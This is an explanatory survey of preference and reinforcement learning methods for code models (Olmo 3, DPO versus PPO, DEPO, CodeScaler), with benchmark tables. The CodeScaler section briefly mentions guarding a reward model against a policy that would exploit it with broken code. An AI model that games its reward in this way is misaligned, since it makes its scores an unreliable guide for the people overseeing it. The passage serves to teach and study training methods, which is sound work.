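The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research group, used delta learning for its Olmo 3 models and published the training data and the scores after each stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The "Think" models reason at length before answering, while the "Instruct" models answer directly. All were trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning using an algorithm based on GRPO. The table gives pass@1 in percent.

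| Model | Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think 7B | HumanEval+ | 88.2 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| | MBPP+ | 63.2 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| | LiveCodeBench, release 3 | 67.8 | 75.1 | 75.2 |
| Think 32B | HumanEval+ | 90.0 | 91.6 | 91.4 |
| | MBPP+ | 66.7 | 67.2 | 68.0 |
| | LiveCodeBench, release 3 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 |
| Instruct 7B | HumanEval+ | 69.8 | 72.9 | 77.2 |
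| | MBPP+ | 56.5 | 55.9 | 60.2 |
| | LiveCodeBench, release 3 | 20.0 | 18.8 | 29.5 |
| Instruct 32B | HumanEval+ | 80.8 | 85.7 | 86.7 |
| | MBPP+ | 61.5 | 63.6 | 65.1 |
| | LiveCodeBench, release 3 | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 |

On LiveCodeBench, DPO produced most of the total gain for three of the four models. The exception, Instruct 7B, lost 1.2 points after DPO and gained 10.7 from reinforcement learning. The researchers later extended Think 32B's reinforcement learning from 750 to 2,300 steps, which raised its contest mathematics scores by four to six points but left its LiveCodeBench score at 83.3%.

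This comparison is biased towards DPO because it came first and could make the easier gains. Ettinger and colleagues therefore also trained the 7B Think model with reinforcement learning directly after SFT, using one run of 1,000 steps for each starting point.

| Training of Think 7B | HumanEval+ | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 88.2 | 67.8 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 87.9 | 70.7 |
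| SFT, then DPO | 91.4 | 75.1 |
| SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning | 89.9 | 73.4 |

DPO alone gave the best coding scores, but all three stages together gave the best average over ten benchmarks, most of them outside coding. The comparison does not show that DPO is the better algorithm, because the DPO pairs contained answers from Qwen3 32B, which scores about 90% on LiveCodeBench, whereas reinforcement learning on code used only test results. Coding problems also made up just 22% of the reinforcement learning data.

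### Pairs made without running any code

For each request in the Think data, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen answer and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth the size, wrote the rejected one. The researchers filtered the chosen answers by topic and removed those in which a model named itself, but did not check whether the programs worked.

The two models' benchmark scores can be used to estimate how often such labels match correctness. On LiveCodeBench, the larger model solves 89.6% of problems and the smaller one 34.4%. If the two succeed independently, 59% of pairs are in the right order, 38% are tied and 4% are reversed. If the larger model solves everything that the smaller one does, 55% are in the right order and none are reversed. Both figures are well above the 37% for DSTC's pairs, which needed model-written tests. But the requests in the training data may be easier or harder than those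 in the benchmark.

A development version of the 7B model scored 67.0% on LiveCodeBench. DPO on the preference pairs raised the score to 72.6%, while SFT on only the chosen answers from those pairs lowered it to 55.1%. This comparison is close to a fair test of what the rejected answers add.

Ettinger and colleagues suggest that SFT failed because the chosen answers were worse than the data the model had already seen. That explanation is uncertain, since Qwen3 32B outscored the 7B model on all ten benchmarks in the comparison. Unsuitable training settings or a different mix of topics could also explain the drop.

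Some evidence suggests that DPO did not mainly teach the models to tell correct code from faulty code. Adding more coding requests to the pairs for the Instruct models lowered their coding scores. The chosen answers also tended to be longer than the rejected ones, which could encourage longer reasoning and help on hard problems. For the Instruct models, the researchers limited the length difference in chat pairs to 100 tokens.

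The Instruct data also included answers rated by a GPT model. At first, most of those answers came from strong models, and DPO on them lowered a development model's LiveCodeBench score from 17.9% to 14.7%. The researchers then added answers from weak models to each group and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, which raised the score to 19.1%. Pairs based only on model size gave 22.0%, and combining both kinds of pairs gave 21.1%.

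In PLUM, crashing programs and damaged copies made poor rejected answers, which seems to conflict with the need for a large gap. But the damaged copies shared nearly all their text with the chosen programs, while a small model writes a separate answer, usually with worse reasoning throughout.

### DPO against PPO on contest problems

The debate over preference training and reinforcement learning began before GRPO became common. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) compared DPO with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that also trains a second network to predict rewards. They report that PPO outperformed DPO in every comparison, from chat to programming contests.

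Their best-known result is on CodeContests. A 34-billion-parameter model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the problems when it could submit ten of the 1,000 programs it generated for each. The previous best, AlphaCode with 41 billion parameters, had solved 16.4%. This was an advance in 2024, but the two systems started from different models, so the comparison is weak evidence about the algorithms.

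The theoretical part of the paper gives a three-answer example much like the one in the six-preference study. The reference model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each and never writes the third. After training on a single comparison of the first two, DPO can settle on probabilities of 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for the three answers. PPO cannot reach this result because giving the third answer any probability would make the penalty for drifting from the reference model infinite.

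Xu and colleagues conclude that every solution PPO can find also minimises the DPO loss, but that some policies that minimise the DPO loss are not PPO solutions. The second claim depends on some text having zero probability. A language model gives every possible text at least a tiny probability, and then any policy is the best solution for some reward that fits the pairs equally well. In practice, PPO samples new answers during training, so its KL penalty applies to what the model currently writes, whereas ordinary DPO trains only on stored pairs.

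In a small simulation with eight requests and eight answers, DPO raised the probability of one answer that was not in the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23. In the same study, DPO worked better when the preference pairs resembled the model's own output.

Later results are more mixed. In Olmo 3, DPO on stored pairs from other models beat reinforcement learning on both coding benchmarks. Reinforcement learning on the full range of tasks also worked better after DPO than without it. Continuing to collect new pairs during training can also reduce DPO's weakness on unseen answers.

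### Collecting new pairs during training (DEPO)

*Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, May 2026) presents DEPO, short for data-dependent exploration for preference optimization. For each coding problem, the model writes two programs and the researchers run both on the problem's tests. The program that passes more tests becomes the chosen one. If they tie, the one with fewer compilation or runtime errors is chosen. The new pair is added to the old ones for the next DPO update.

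This rule produces many tied pairs. It also ranks a program that passes three of ten tests above one that passes two, although both are wrong. In Sol-Ver, a similarly lenient rule lowered the model's score, but there the model had also written the tests.

DEPO's main addition is a bonus for exploring kinds of answers that earlier comparisons covered poorly. It summarises each pair as a vector $\psi$, the difference between the model's internal representations of the two answers, and computes

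$$b = \gamma\sqrt{\psi^\top V^{-1}\psi}, \qquad V = \lambda I + \sum_s \psi_s\psi_s^\top$$

The sum runs over all earlier pairs. If $\lambda = 1$ and 24 earlier pairs had unit vectors pointing the same way, a new pair in that direction gets a bonus of $\gamma/\sqrt{25}$, or $0.2\gamma$. A pair in an unexplored direction gets the full $\gamma$. The bonus raises the estimated chance that the less familiar answer is better, so the model does not drop it after only a few comparisons.

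The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on some LiveCodeBench problems and tested it on others. For the DPO runs, they also collected new pairs over three rounds.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.1 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| DPO with new pairs | 57.6 | 14.5 | 8.7 |
| DEPO | 62.5 | 18.8 | 9.7 |

The starting model unexpectedly did better on hard problems than on medium ones. Some of the gain on medium problems may come from fixing a problem with the answer format, or the medium set may be small. The experiment has no comparison with GRPO on the same problems, so it supports the exploration bonus but does not show whether online DPO can replace reinforcement learning.

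### Turning old training runs into a reward model (CodeScaler)

A reinforcement learning run produces large numbers of tested programs, which developers often discard. In February 2026, *CodeScaler* showed how to reuse them. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on the 24,000 verified problems and saved the programs it generated during training, which range from poor early attempts to much better late ones. They paired passing programs with failing ones and added programs written for a different problem as further bad examples.

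They trained a reward model on the pairs, then used its scores in place of test results in a second GRPO run. To stop the new model from exploiting the reward model with broken code, they gave an answer a score of zero unless it contained a single block of syntactically valid code. Every valid program received a positive score.

The table gives average pass@1 scores on LiveCodeBench, CodeContests, MBPP and problems from Codeforces, a contest site. All the runs used the same 24,000 problems.

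| Reward used in GRPO | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 25.0 | 31.8 |
| Test results | 37.0 | 39.1 |
| Skywork, a general reward model | 29.3 | 35.1 |
| AceCodeRM, an earlier reward model for code | 33.2 | 38.2 |
| CodeScaler | 38.6 | 43.4 |

CodeScaler's reward model ranked a correct program above an incorrect one 87.9% of the time, so it makes more errors than the tests it learned from. The researchers credit its success to its graded scores, which let it rank the programs in a group even when all of them fail their tests.

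The comparison does not hold compute fixed, though. CodeScaler first needs a complete reinforcement learning run with tests, then reward model training, then a second run. Using all that compute for a longer run with tests might have closed some of the gap.

A reward model can also score programs for problems that have no tests. When *CodeScaler* added 20,000 such problems, the 8B model's average rose from 38.6% to 39.6%. The paper highlights a gain of 14.6 points over the base model, but the model achieved nearly all of that gain without the extra problems.

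Better tests produced better pairs. In another experiment, the researchers trained a second reward model on programs from a run with synthetic tests. Models trained with its scores did worse on all three benchmarks reported, including by 0.7 points on LiveCodeBench and 4.4 on Codeforces.

Counting programs as good if they passed more than 70% of the tests lowered the overall average by only 0.6 points. This looser rule lowered scores by 4.8 points on MBPP but raised them by 1.1 on CodeContests and 1.8 on Codeforces. On hard problems, a nearly correct program may be a useful example when fully correct ones are rare.

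### Where offline pairs are still in use

Reinforcement learning with test rewards is now the usual way to make code more correct when reliable tests exist. *CodeScaler* treats it as the standard baseline, and the 2026 work on self-play and on auditing software tasks mostly uses it too. Ettinger and colleagues note that most of the recent open projects on reasoning models left out preference training. One exception, SmolLM3, used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

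Offline pairs can still be useful as a stage between SFT and reinforcement learning, as in Olmo 3. Olmo 3 doesn't run programs to make its pairs, but it uses tests in the other two stages, to filter programs for SFT and to reward them in reinforcement learning. For some of the reinforcement learning problems, a model wrote both the solution and the tests. The researchers kept a solution if it passed more than 80% of its tests, then deleted the tests it failed. If the solution was wrong, this could remove the test that exposed the bug.

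The pairs in Olmo 3 also affect qualities that tests do not measure. The limit on length differences made the Instruct models' answers shorter, which lowered some scores after DPO but led to better scores after reinforcement learning. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model's answers could be at most 8,000 tokens long, so writing concisely left room for more reasoning.

Another reason to keep the DPO stage is that it takes less compute than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning for the 7B Think model took about 15 days at first and 6 days after the researchers improved their software, with most of the compute spent on generating answers. DPO went through its stored pairs once. Offline pairs also remain common in research on small models, such as STEP-KTODER, and for code that is hard to run, such as the smart contracts in RAPO-Sol.
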